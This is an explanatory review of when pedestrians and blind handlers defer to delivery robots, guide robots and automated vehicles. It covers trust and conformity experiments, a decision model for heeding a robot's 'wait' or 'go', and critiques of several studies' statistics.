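# When people defer to a robot's judgement on roads and pavements

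## What counts as deferring to a robot on the road

Deferring to a robot means acting on its choice against one's own judgement. A pedestrian defers if they think a gap in the traffic is too short but follow a delivery robot into the road anyway. They also defer if they were about to cross but stay put because the robot is standing still. A robot's "choice" or "judgement" here means whatever its software selects, such as going or waiting, or moving left or right.

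Deference to robots is studied in human-robot interaction, a field between engineering and psychology that takes much of its vocabulary from older research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. Researchers use "trust", "reliance" and "compliance" in overlapping senses, so these terms need clarifying before they are applied to behaviour on a street. Many acts that look like deference are something else, such as stepping round an obstacle or having already decided to do what the robot suggests.

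### The robots and where people meet them

Delivery robots are roughly knee-high wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries along the pavement. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports that they operate in cities in the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Jacobs, in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, reports that Serve Robotics, an American operator, went from about 100 robots to roughly 2,000 in a year. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reports that Coco Robotics' latest model can also use streets and cycle lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 miles per hour.

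A typical encounter comes from Seoul, where Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked beside commercial delivery robots for a week in each of two districts. In the busier district, the robots had to cross a junction with traffic lights to make their deliveries, among commuters who were often on the phone and seldom looked down. When people were in its path, a robot sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice asking them to let it pass. People consistently made room, and the robot rarely steered round them. Cheon and Shin call their findings partial because the paper mainly sets out a fieldwork method. Nearly everyone the robots met was a bystander, a person who meets a robot in public without having chosen to use it.

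An automated vehicle is a car, van or bus driven by software. When a vehicle slows as it approaches a crossing without traffic lights, a pedestrian might look to a human driver for a nod or a wave. An automated vehicle may have no one in the driver's seat, which leaves the pedestrian with only its movement to go by, or perhaps an external display that uses lights, text or symbols to communicate with people outside.

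Guide robots lead people who are blind or have low vision, usually by a rigid handle on a four-legged machine. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), Golemo, Moniz and colleagues describe one they built from a commercial robot dog for about 2,000 dollars. The person holding the handle, called the handler, presses buttons to start or stop, change speed, or ask for a turn at the next opportunity. The robot keeps to the path and steers round obstacles and pedestrians.

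Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, imagine a blind handler who wants to cross a road and does not know that a car is coming. Her robot stands still. She gives the command "hop up", which urges a stalling guide dog forward, and the robot should refuse. Dog trainers call such a refusal intelligent disobedience. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the school teaches its dogs to ignore certain commands, such as one to cross against traffic. Mirsky and Stone proposed the robot version as a research challenge and wrote that the autonomous systems of the time lacked the understanding it requires.

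### Trust is an attitude and following is an act

Trust is the expectation that a robot will serve one's interests when one could be harmed. A person can have that expectation without acting on it.

Lee and See (2004) based their review, *Trust in automation*, on the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is an act. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to the act if circumstances permit. They made the distinction because if "trust" meant the act, anything else that alters the act, such as workload or self-confidence, would be mistaken for trust. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on.

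Definitions of trust differ. Lee and See found that the most widely used one came from Mayer and colleagues in 1995, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) observes that human-robot interaction research has no agreed definition either. Some definitions treat trust as an attitude, others as a willingness or as reliance.

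Researchers have used how often people agree with an AI system and follow it to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that these are separate ideas. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites work in which the trust people perceive in themselves differs from the trust they demonstrate. On a pavement, for example, a man who thinks delivery robots are a menace will still step aside for one that is about to hit him, while a woman who thinks they are excellent may ignore one waiting at the kerb because her bus is about to leave. A prediction based on a trust questionnaire would wrongly identify her as the one who acts on the robot's choice.

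### Copying, complying and giving way

Conformity is changing one's choice, without being asked, to match what others do or say. The pedestrian who walks after the delivery robot is conforming. In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) define conformity as any change of behaviour that matches the group, though they note that some psychologists use the word only for giving in to group pressure.

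The standard distinction between reasons why she might conform comes from the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard in 1955. Informational influence is following others because they may know better. For example, the robot's sensors may have picked up a gap in the traffic that she missed. Normative influence is following others to meet their expectations or avoid disapproval, as when somebody hangs back at the kerb because everyone else is waiting and she does not want to look reckless. Both can affect a person at once, and they look the same to an observer across the street. They should respond to different remedies, though, because evidence that a robot is often wrong gives a person reason to stop relying on it for information, but no reason to stop following it out of politeness.

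Compliance is doing what a robot requests or signals when one could refuse. In *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022) add that the person must have perceived and understood the signal. Somebody who drifts to the left while reading a message and happens to clear the robot's path has not complied, even though the movement matched the request. Mirsky and Stone want a guide robot to make the final decision in certain dangerous situations, using enough force to stop the handler if necessary. A handler whom the robot physically holds back has neither complied nor deferred, because she had no choice.

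Yielding to a robot means letting it pass first, which a person can do without accepting its judgement. A Chicago resident whom MyJoyOnline interviewed had to dodge a delivery robot while walking with his family, and later launched a petition to suspend the robots until the city had tested their safety. He yielded to the robot but plainly did not think it should have gone first.

Guidance through a handle is the hardest case to classify. When a robot like Milo steers round a bollard and the handler goes with it, she usually had no opinion about the bollard for the robot to override, so she is relying on the robot without deferring to it. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) summarises a video study by Due of blind travellers in a street, some with a guide dog and some with a remotely operated robot dog. Due describes the traveller and guide as producing the route together, rather than the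 traveller simply delegating it. Within such cooperation, deference occurs at particular moments, for example when the handler would have walked on but stops because the handle has stopped.

### Why agreement reveals nothing

Suppose a researcher films a woman and a delivery robot waiting at the same kerb. The robot sets off, and she sets off a second later. She may have followed the robot, or she may have seen the same gap in the traffic and been slower to start. Nobody can tell from the film, because she would have done the same in either case.

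A person and a robot will usually agree about whether it is safe to cross. Suppose the person is right 99.5 percent of the time and the robot 99 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree at about 1.5 percent of moments, so only about 15 of every thousand filmed moments can show whether the person defers. A researcher who scored the other 985 as "followed the robot" would report near-total obedience from people who might have ignored it throughout.

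Experimenters get round this by manufacturing disagreement. Salomons and colleagues had participants play a picture-matching game with three small robots in a laboratory. Each participant first chose a card alone, and in the rounds that counted the software made all three robots choose a different, equally reasonable card. In a separate laboratory task, Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, asked 75 people to estimate lengths on a screen, showed them a partner's estimate, and let them settle anywhere between the two. They measured influence as

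influence = a / d

where d is the distance between the two estimates and a is how far the participant moved towards the partner. A score of 0 means that she kept her own answer and 1 that she adopted the partner's. When the estimates coincide, d is zero and there is nothing to measure. The experimenters had the software draw a new partner's estimate in half of the cases where the first one landed within half a centimetre of the participant's.

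People sometimes switch to a robot's answer for reasons of their own, so a switch alone does not prove deference. Salomons and colleagues therefore included a control group that could not see the robots' first answers. Its 15 members switched to the robots' card in 6 percent of the critical rounds, compared with 29 percent for the 15 people who could see those answers, and only the difference can be attributed to the robots. Boos and colleagues apply the same logic to compliance, which they say exists when people take a necessary action more often with the signal than without it.

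On a street, researchers have no clear record of what somebody thought before the robot signalled. For field data, Boos and colleagues propose that if people neither notice nor understand a signal, about half of them should act in line with it by chance. That is a poor baseline at the kerb of a busy road, where almost everyone waits whatever a robot does. A better baseline would be how people behave at the same kerb in the same traffic without the robot. Researchers can also look for people who step forward and then back, or interview people afterwards, though pedestrians sometimes avoid an obstacle and cannot recall that it was there.

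### When deference is justified

Whether people ought to defer to a robot is a separate question from whether they do, and a short calculation helps answer it. Suppose a pedestrian judges correctly whether crossing is safe with probability p, and a robot does so with probability r, which is its reliability in the situation at hand. Assume also that each is equally accurate at safe and unsafe moments, that their errors are independent, and that safe and unsafe moments are equally likely, so the odds of safety are 1 to 1 before either judges.

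At a safe moment she judges "wait" with probability 1 − p, and at an unsafe one with probability p, so her "wait" multiplies the odds of safety by (1 − p)/p. The robot's "go" multiplies them by r/(1 − r), by the same reasoning. Because the errors are independent, the factors multiply. If she judges "wait" and the robot "go", then

odds that crossing is safe = [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − p)/p]

and if she judges "go" and the robot "wait",

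odds that crossing is safe = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − r)/r]

Better-than-even odds of safety do not justify stepping out, since a collision is far worse than a short delay. Crossing is worthwhile on average only if the odds of safety exceed the loss from being hit divided by the gain from crossing now.

As an illustration, if p = 0.995 and L = 100, her own "go" puts the odds of safety at 199 to 1. This exceeds the required 100 to 1, so she may cross if she is alone. If a robot beside her waits, the odds fall below 100 to 1 once r exceeds about 0.67, so she should wait even if the robot is right only slightly more than two times in three. If instead she judges "wait" and the robot judges "go", her judgement puts the odds at 1 to 199, and the robot's must raise them above 100 to 1 before she may cross. That requires an r above about 0.99995, or fewer than one error in about 20,000 judgements.

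An L of 100 is surely too low when a serious injury is weighed against a few seconds saved, but the lopsidedness does not depend on that exact value. Her odds of being right are p/(1 − p), and the robot's are r/(1 − r). The robot's "wait" should prevail when its odds exceed hers divided by L, and its "go" only when its odds exceed hers multiplied by L. The two thresholds therefore differ by a factor of L squared, which is 10,000 in the example and grows quickly as the stakes rise. Both thresholds also depend on her own accuracy, as the following values for L = 100 show.

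| Her accuracy p | Robot's "wait" should override her "go" if r exceeds | Robot's "go" should override her "wait" if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a guess) | No threshold: her "go" alone does not justify crossing | 0.990 |
| 0.95 | No threshold: her "go" alone does not justify crossing | 0.9995 |
| 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.99995 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.999999 |

This is an argument for intelligent disobedience in guide robots. A handler does well to heed a robot's refusal to cross even if the robot is only moderately reliable, but it needs to be nearly perfect before she should follow it into the road despite her own hesitation.

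### Overtrust and calibrated trust

Overtrust is relying on a robot more than its reliability and the severity of a possible error justify. With the example's numbers, stopping for a robot with r = 0.9 is sensible, but stepping out behind the same robot against one's own judgement is overtrust, even if the person's opinion of the robot hasn't changed. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. This definition leaves out the severity of an error, which on a road mostly determines whether relying on the robot is justified.

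Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the robot's actual reliability. Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe this as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. A high score on a trust scale is therefore neither good nor bad until one knows how reliable the robot is. Lee and See also consider trust's resolution, which is how finely it tracks capability, and its specificity, which is how far it attaches to particular functions. A pedestrian's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a delivery robot equally in sunshine and in a snowstorm. If she trusts it to stop before it reaches her but not to pick a gap in the traffic, her trust has good specificity.

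Trusting automation too much or too little can have bad consequences. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. In traffic, a driver who trusts an automated car too much also endangers other road users, as Kraus et al. (2019) note in *The more you know*. People in experiments have followed robots that had already shown faults, which suggests that the danger is real.

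### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that their errors are independent. Fog hides an approaching car from both her eyes and the robot's cameras, and a parked van can block both views when they stand side by side. Suppose p = 0.995 and r = 0.99, and that both are misled at once at four moments in every thousand. If their errors were independent, the odds of safety when both say "go" would be nearly 20,000 to 1. With the shared errors, they are about 250 to 1, hardly better than the 199 to 1 she had alone. The robot's agreement should then give her little extra reassurance, and when both are misled, she sees no disagreement that could alert her to the danger.

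Shared errors also weaken the case for heeding the robot's "wait". If the robot also makes four-fifths of her mistakes, it seldom catches them, and the reliability it needs before its "wait" should override her "go" rises from 0.67 to about 0.90. Its "go" could then override her "wait" only if the robot almost never erred when she was right.

The even starting odds are a simplification. On a road where only one moment in five is safe, all the odds fall to a quarter of their previous values, so her own "go" at p = 0.995 yields about 50 to 1, which no longer justifies crossing. Real machines also don't err equally in both directions. A cautious robot might wait at 40 percent of safe moments and 99.9 percent of unsafe ones. With even starting odds, its "wait" is weak evidence but still lowers her odds from 199 to about 80 to 1, too low to justify crossing. Its "go" multiplies the odds by 600,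 but if her own judgement is "wait", the combined odds are only 3 to 1.

Both p and r change with the scene. *Intelligent Guide Robots for People who are Blind or have Low Vision* (2022) reports that at some crossings without signals or stop signs, blind pedestrians cannot hear approaching cars early enough to be confident that the road is clear, even when it is quiet. Somebody who needs seven seconds to cross and hears a car only when it is less than seven seconds away may have a p far below 0.995 at that kerb. The upper rows of the table then apply, and a robot's "go" can be worth considering at a lower r, though r must still be high. Because r varies with light, weather and road layout, an operator's average over a whole city is a poor guide to r at one junction. The person and the robot will also tend to disagree more often in difficult scenes, where both are less reliable than their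 averages.

Only judgements about whether the person can cross safely count towards r in the formula. A gap that is long enough for a delivery robot may be too short for an older person walking behind it. Golemo and colleagues found the same problem in earlier guide robots. Many plan paths on the assumption that the handler keeps a fixed position relative to the robot, so the paths may be safe for the robot but unsafe for the handler.

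Finally, a pedestrian does not know p or r and has to guess them. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' study guessed badly. Their estimates of length were off by about 20 percent and their partner's by about 10 percent, yet without feedback on who was right, they rated their own accuracy above their partner's on average. Similarly, a bystander at a kerb meets one robot for a few seconds, and nobody tells her how often it is wrong.

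## Conformity to robots in the laboratory and at the kerb

People who cannot tell how often a robot is wrong might still trust their own eyes when the right answer is plainly visible. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would do this when other people gave wrong answers, and most laboratory studies of conformity to robots adapt his experiment.

### Asch's lines

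Salomons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a participant joined a group of six to eight other people and said which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The others were actors, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line before the participant answered. People who did the task alone chose correctly 99 percent of the time, but participants in the group gave the actors' wrong answer in an average of 37 percent of those 12 rounds.

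This comes very close to deference as defined here, since the participants could see the right answer and gave another. Asch attributed this to social pressure, or normative influence. However, Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023) report in *Asch Meets HRI* that participants tended to explain their mistakes by doubting their own eyesight. If they sincerely believed that the others saw better, the influence was partly informational. Bernotat and colleagues also point out that Asch's participants were a small number of young white male students in a conservative period in America, and that some later attempts to replicate the result failed.

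Asch also varied the number of actors in the group. Conformity increased with more actors, but adding more than three made little difference, which is one reason robot experiments often use three robots.

### Robots in place of the actors

In 2014 Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues ran the line task with four humanoid NAO robots and added a second task in which people gave the past tense of verbs. Some items had a clear answer and others were ambiguous. According to Bernotat and colleagues' summary, participants conformed to human actors but not to the robots, and conformed more on the ambiguous items. Masahiro Shiomi and Norihiro Hagita also found no significant conformity when they used Asch's lines in 2016. They compared answers given alone with answers given alongside robots that either did or did not look at one another before answering.

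Neither result rules out some influence from the robots, since a small experiment can miss a modest effect. Salomons and colleagues also note that participants in the 2014 study's baseline condition pressed a button instead of speaking their answers aloud, so the baseline and robot groups differed in two ways.

Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that children conform to robots and adults resist them. They put 20 people in each group and again used NAO robots and Asch's lines. Adults conformed to a group of humans but not to a group of robots. In a second experiment, children aged seven to nine judged the lines significantly less accurately when the robots gave wrong answers than when the children worked alone. The children were not tested with a human group, so the experiment leaves open whether other children would have swayed them more than the robots did.

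Salomons and colleagues, also in 2018, found the first clear sign of conformity among adults in their picture-matching game. Ten of the 15 people who saw the robots' first answers switched to the robots' card at least once in the six critical rounds, compared with three of the 15 who did not see them. In 2022, Xin Qin and colleagues returned to an Asch-type task, using a single NAO robot. Adults showed some tendency to conform to it, as they did to human companions.

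Elson and colleagues (2022) moved the line task online. Their 119 participants, aged 19 to 24, joined what looked like a video call with seven NAO robots. Just over half did not conform, which Bernotat and colleagues compare with 26 percent in Asch's experiment. Conformity fell significantly after the first half of the session.

The most recent of these experiments used two robots that sometimes disagreed with each other. For *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 students and researchers at Ghent University who worked in the building where the experiment took place. Each sat between two Furhat robots, humanoid heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, the participant looked at a set of images and picked which of two words described it better. The robots then announced their choices in turn, and the participant could keep or change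 their answer. The researchers had tested the images on 60 other people and kept only sets that fitted both words about equally well.

Participants changed their answers in 22.7 percent of trials when both robots disagreed with them, in 1 to 3 percent when only one did, and never when neither did. They also took about 1.4 seconds longer to settle on a final answer when both robots disagreed than when only one did. One robot had earlier talked about the images in terms of human experience, to suggest that it understood human values. Participants rated that robot as more loyal, but they were not significantly more likely to change an answer when it alone disagreed.

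These percentages come from very few events. Both robots disagreed in 66 of the 357 trials (18.5 percent), so the 22.7 percent amounts to 15 changed answers. Three or four easily persuaded people could have made most of them. The statistical test treated every trial as if it came from a different person, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

A lone dissenting robot may have had so little effect because the other robot had just agreed with the participant, and most people see little reason to abandon an answer that somebody else shares. A pedestrian next to one delivery robot on an empty pavement has no such support, so the 1 to 3 percent should not be read as an estimate of how much a single robot can influence people.

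### Why the experiments conflict

Salomons and colleagues argue that earlier robot groups failed to sway people because the right answer was too obvious. People may be willing to look foolish to keep harmony with other people but not with machines, so a robot can persuade them only when they are unsure. One round of the picture game supports this. All the participants had picked the same card for the word "control", which suggests that they found it easy, and none of them switched to the robots' choice.

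That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the round came fifth of the six critical ones. By then the robots had been wrong at least once, and some participants had already stopped listening to them. Brandstetter's results are a more serious problem for the argument, because people did not conform to the robots even though some items were ambiguous. In contrast, Vollmer's children, Qin's adults and some of Elson's participants went along with robots on tasks of the Asch type, where the answer is fairly plain. So ambiguity makes conformity more likely, but it cannot explain all of these results.

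Perceived competence explains some of the deference that ambiguity does not. Uncertainty gives people a reason to follow the robots only if they think the robots are good at the task. In the picture game, participants who switched to the robots' card and turned out to be right switched again in 55 percent of the next critical rounds, compared with 29 percent for those who switched and turned out to be wrong. More than half of the people whom the robots misled never followed them again. The numbers are again small, since 29 percent of 90 critical rounds is only 26 switches in total. People who had kept their own answer switched next time in about 25 percent of cases, so a bad experience seems to have brought participants back to roughly that rate without pushing them below it.

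When asked why they had changed their answers, 69 percent of the people who saw the robots' choices mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of a majority, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. The ratings of pressure are harder to interpret. Salomons and colleagues report that this group felt more pressure from the robots than the control group did, with average scores of 2.7 and 1.6, and that those who felt more pressure switched more often. But they describe the scale as running from 1 for agreement to 5 for disagreement, so a higher score would mean less pressure. The description is presumably a mistake, but it makes the ratings weaker evidence than the written answers, which point to informational influence.

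Only Vollmer's result supports age as an explanation. It is worrying for road safety because children aged seven to nine already walk to school and could meet delivery robots on the way. But age cannot explain why some groups of adults conform to robots and others do not. The experiments also do not show whether the children trusted the robots' judgement or simply did not want to contradict them.

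Social pressure should be weakest where a robot cannot disapprove of anyone. Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues, in *The robot made me do it*, tested this with 180 psychology students, 154 of them women, who played a gambling game on a computer. Each key press inflated a balloon and added a penny to the player's winnings for that balloon. Players could bank the money at any point, but they lost it if the balloon burst first. A third of the students played alone, and a third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then kept silent. For the remaining third, Pepper gave the instructions and then urged them on with remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when they stopped before 50 presses or when a balloon burst.

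Students beside the silent robot played much like those who were alone. Those whom the robot encouraged pressed the key about 1.2 times as often and burst about 1.4 times as many balloons. After a burst, the typical student who was alone cut her presses by about a fifth, whereas students with the encouraging robot did not significantly change theirs. The mere presence of other people can increase risk-taking, and Hanoch and colleagues suggest that the silent robot did not have this effect because students did not feel that it was judging them.

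What the students did is compliance rather than conformity, since the robot asked for it. Whether it was overtrust is another matter. A balloon in this game survives n presses with probability (128 − n)/128, so a player who always plans to stop at n can expect to earn

n × (128 − n)/128 pence

per balloon. That amount rises until n reaches 64. A robot that nags people who stop before 50 is therefore giving them good advice, and the students who heard it did earn about a fifth more than those who played alone. The experiment shows that a talking robot can make people accept more risk. It does not show that people will accept a bad risk because a robot urges them to, and it had no human encourager with whom to compare the robot.

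### Peers, robots and computers with the same answers

Most of these studies change both the partner's identity and its behaviour, so it is hard to tell which one people respond to. Zonca and colleagues kept the behaviour constant. In their length-estimating task, the same software generated the partner's answers for all 75 participants, but 25 believed the partner was another participant, 25 a humanoid robot called iCub, and 25 a computer. Nobody could see the partner during the task.

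Influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.35 for the supposed robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the person. The gap was widest at the start, when participants had seen almost nothing of their partner's performance. Over the session, estimated influence fell from 36 to 34 percent for the robot and rose from 21 to 25 percent for the person. When the partner's first estimate was far from the participant's own, participants who thought their partner was a human or a computer relied on that partner much less throughout the session than those who thought it was a robot.

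Of the three groups, only the robot group met anyone before the task, which weakens the conclusion that people expect more of robots. iCub turned to look at these participants, waved, introduced itself and said that they would play together. A friendly greeting alone might make people more willing to listen, so a fair test would have introduced the human partner in the same way.

The experiment also separates informational from normative influence better than most. Participants who rated the robot or computer as more accurate relative to themselves also followed it more. Participants with a human partner showed no such link, so something besides perceived accuracy, such as politeness, seems to have shaped how much they changed their answers. This is consistent with the reasons people gave in the picture game.

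None of the three groups followed its partner nearly enough. With average errors of about 20 percent for participants and 10 percent for the partner, and assuming that these are random and unrelated, the best compromise gives the partner's answer a weight of roughly

20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

which is more than twice the weight that even the robot received. So greater influence from a robot is not the same as overtrust, and here it brought people slightly closer to the right answer. Had the software made the partner worse than the participants, the same readiness to follow it would have done harm, and without feedback the participants would have had little chance of noticing.

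### How pedestrians follow other pedestrians

How well people lead each other across a road is a useful baseline for asking whether robots can do it. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed crossings with traffic lights at three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. In Strasbourg, 41.9 percent of 3,814 crossings were against the red light, compared with 2.1 percent of 1,631 in Nagoya. Among people who reached the kerb while the light was red, the figures were 76.3 and 5.7 percent.

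Twice as many pedestrians followed somebody else across on red in Strasbourg as in Nagoya. Across both cities, people took longer to follow another person on red than on green. Pelé and colleagues think this may be because they checked the traffic first. Pedestrians hesitated less if they had been waiting a long time. Earlier researchers had seen pedestrians start to follow somebody into the road, judge it too dangerous and step back.

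Pelé and colleagues treated a red-light crossing as collective if one pedestrian left within the average crossing time of another. This definition includes both people who copied others and people who merely saw the same gap in traffic. The difference between the cities is so large that culture, enforcement or road layout must matter a great deal, so a result about copying in one city may not hold in another.

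Pedestrians seem less likely to cross on red when others are waiting. In *Crossing at a red light*, Rosenbloom (2009) observed 1,392 pedestrians at an urban crossing between 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning. Those who arrived during a red phase were more likely to cross when fewer people were waiting at the kerb. She attributes this to social control, meaning that people obey the rule more when others can see them break it. Another possible explanation is that fewer people wait at the kerb when traffic is light, which also makes crossing easier.

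Pelé and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing their results with their earlier study of people who crossed alone. In the earlier study, 67 percent of people in France and 6.9 percent in Japan crossed on red, compared with 41.9 and 2.1 percent in the later one. They infer that being with others greatly reduces violations. But the later figures include people who arrived on green and had no red light to disobey. Among people who arrived on red, the French rate was 76.3 percent, higher than the 67 percent in the earlier study. Unless the earlier study also counted people who arrived on green, the comparison cannot support the claim, and Rosenbloom's analysis is the better evidence for it.

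Wang, Gabbana and Toschi (2025) made a much larger set of observations in a place with no traffic. In *Avalanches of choice*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in February 2026, they used overhead sensors to track about 100,000 passengers leaving trains at Eindhoven station between March 2021 and March 2024. Passengers could take a direct route to the exit or a slightly longer one round a kiosk. Between 71 and 97 percent took the direct route, depending on which part of the platform they started from.

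A passenger was more likely to take either route if the person immediately ahead had taken it. To check that this was not just families and friends staying together, the researchers identified groups by whether people walked close together, changed speed together and headed the same way. The pattern remained after they removed these groups, and it held however crowded the direct route was. It also produced runs of passengers who all took the same route, the "avalanches" of the title.

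Wang and colleagues then built a model in which each passenger takes the route with the lower perceived cost,

T = f × r × S × t

where t is the walking time, which grows as the route fills up. The factor S adds random variation in walking speed, f raises the cost of the route that fewer people are using, and r lowers the cost of the route that the person directly ahead has just taken. The model reproduced the observed choices, and the researchers concluded that copying the person ahead mattered more than following the crowd in general or differences in walking speed.

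This is good evidence of conformity among strangers, although nobody assigned the leaders at random and the sensors may have missed something that influenced successive passengers alike, such as a trolley in the way. It is weaker evidence of deference. If, as the researchers assume, passengers did not know which route was better, most had no firm judgement to give up. A wrong choice also delayed them by only a few seconds, so the same people might still refuse to follow a stranger in front of a lorry.

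The runs of identical choices suggest a danger that experiments with one participant at a time would miss. If, for example, one pedestrian in ten followed a delivery robot off the kerb and others followed her, the robot's choice would affect people who never looked at it. Nobody in the Eindhoven study walked behind a robot, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

### Three delivery robots at a red light

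In the experiment closest to this question, two researchers at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology showed 30 people, 15 men and 15 women aged 23 to 35, videos of a man waiting to cross a narrow one-way road with three companions. They presented the study at a robotics conference in Abu Dhabi in October 2024. The companions were all humans, all Temi personal assistant robots, or all low wheeled robots with a delivery box on top. Each video lasted about 20 seconds and had two versions, one in which the companions crossed on red and one in which they waited. Participants imagined that they were the man and said whether they would jaywalk.

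Every participant watched all the videos, in random order. The researchers filmed the crossing on a green light and zoomed in to keep the light out of view, so nobody actually crossed on red. They also asked participants to disregard the amount of traffic, which they could not control while filming outdoors.

| Companions | Would cross after the companions crossed | Would cross after the companions waited | Difference |
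|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 77 percentage points |
| Three Temi robots | 18 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 47 percentage points |
| Three box-carrying robots | 16 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 27 percentage points |

All three kinds of companion influenced people's answers. Even the box-carrying robots moved the answers by 27 points, but human companions moved them nearly three times as much. This difference counts against the researchers' conclusion that people conform to robots much as they do to humans.

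They based their conclusion on a test of whether the type of companion was related to the decision to jaywalk. The test combined the answers given after the companions crossed with those given after they waited. The totals were nearly the same, at 25 of 60 for the humans, 22 of 60 for the Temi robots and 24 of 60 for the box-carrying robots, and the test found no significant relationship (p = 0.85).

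But the pooling removes what the researchers wanted to measure. If participants copied human companions perfectly, 30 of 30 would cross when the companion crossed and 0 of 30 when the companion waited. If they ignored robots altogether and crossed half the time, 15 of 30 would cross in each case. Both totals would be 30 of 60, so the test would show no difference between complete conformity and none.

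The published counts allow a rough test of whether the companions' behaviour mattered more for one type than for another. The difference for humans is 50 percentage points larger than for the box-carrying robots, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 21 to 79, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. For humans against Temi robots, the gap is 30 points, with an interval from about 3 to 57, but this result is fragile because it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance if one compares odds instead of percentages. Between the two kinds of robot, the gap is 20 points and the interval includes zero.

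Like the researchers' own test, these intervals wrongly treat the 180 answers as if they came from 180 people, when 30 people gave six each. Somebody who never jaywalks will say no six times, and her last five answers add much less information than those of five new people would. Correcting for this requires each person's full set of answers, which can't be recovered from the totals. If people differ only in how inclined they are to jaywalk in general, the correction would narrow the intervals, because comparing each person with herself cancels out that inclination, but other patterns could widen them.

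The paper mentions a control condition, intended as a baseline, but reports no result for it. Without that result, readers cannot tell whether the paper's second claim is right, that people conformed more to companions who waited than to companions who crossed. Participants' answers matched the waiting companions in 77 of 90 cases and the crossing companions in 58 of 90, but some of those people would have made the same choice anyway. If 80 percent of these participants would have waited with no companions, the waiting companions raised that figure by about 6 points and the crossing companions lowered it by about 44. If half would have waited, the waiting companions had the larger effect.

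Some of the other reported numbers are inconsistent. The researchers wanted to compare robots that differed in human-likeness, and participants rated Temi at 3.2 and the box-carrying robot at 2.9 on a seven-point scale. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives a t-statistic of −0.63 for 30 people, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5. Either the statistic is misprinted or participants did not reliably see one robot as more human-like than the other. Two percentages in the results table are also swapped, although the counts beside them add up correctly.

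The ratings of the companions may help explain why the robots had less effect. Participants thought the robots were significantly more likely to be malfunctioning when they crossed on red than when they waited. A human who crosses on red might have seen that the road is clear, but a robot might have failed to detect the light, in which case its crossing would not be evidence about the traffic. This would fit the laboratory evidence that people follow robots mainly for information. However, the researchers did not ask participants to explain their answers, and more than half still said that they would cross after the robots.

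Even a perfect analysis of these answers would not show how people behave at a kerb. The researchers acknowledge that deciding to jaywalk differs from doing it, and that women had to imagine themselves as a man. Saying yes also carried no risk, and participants were told to disregard traffic, the main thing a pedestrian has to judge, so they were mostly deciding whether to break a rule in front of others. They also watched one video after another in which only the companions changed, so they could have guessed the experiment's purpose and answered accordingly.

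A stronger version would take one answer from each person. It would need up to about 200 people in each of four groups, or about 800 in all, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point gap between the influence of humans and that of robots. Researchers could safely place waiting robots at a crossing on some days and not others, and count the people who cross on red, but they could not ethically have robots lead people into real traffic.

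The waiting robots also deserve attention because a moderately reliable robot's "wait" is worth heeding at a kerb, but its "go" seldom is. In the videos, one participant in 30 said they would cross while three humans waited, compared with eight while three box-carrying robots waited. If people behave the same way on a street, more of them will cross on red beside waiting robots than beside waiting humans. The paper gives no result for people without companions, so the videos cannot show whether the waiting robots held anybody back. A count at a real crossing could.

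## Acting on an automated vehicle's signal to cross

Makers can fit automated vehicles with an external display that shows whether an approaching vehicle is going to stop, whereas a delivery robot waiting at a kerb can influence people without signalling to them. A pedestrian who steps out because of the vehicle's display is relying on it for her safety, so a wrong signal could kill her.

### What pedestrians read from a vehicle

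Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, divide the cues that pedestrians use into implicit and explicit ones. Implicit cues come from the vehicle's movement, such as its speed, distance and braking. Explicit cues, such as eye contact, posture and hand gestures, come from the driver and disappear when nobody is driving.

Researchers disagree about how much pedestrians lose when a vehicle has no driver. Some studies that Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite suggest that people decide whether to cross mainly from a vehicle's movement. If so, the driver's absence would matter only when the movement is ambiguous. For example, a car that begins to slow 40 metres away might be giving way or about to park. A driver's nod would show which, and designers hope that a display can do the same.

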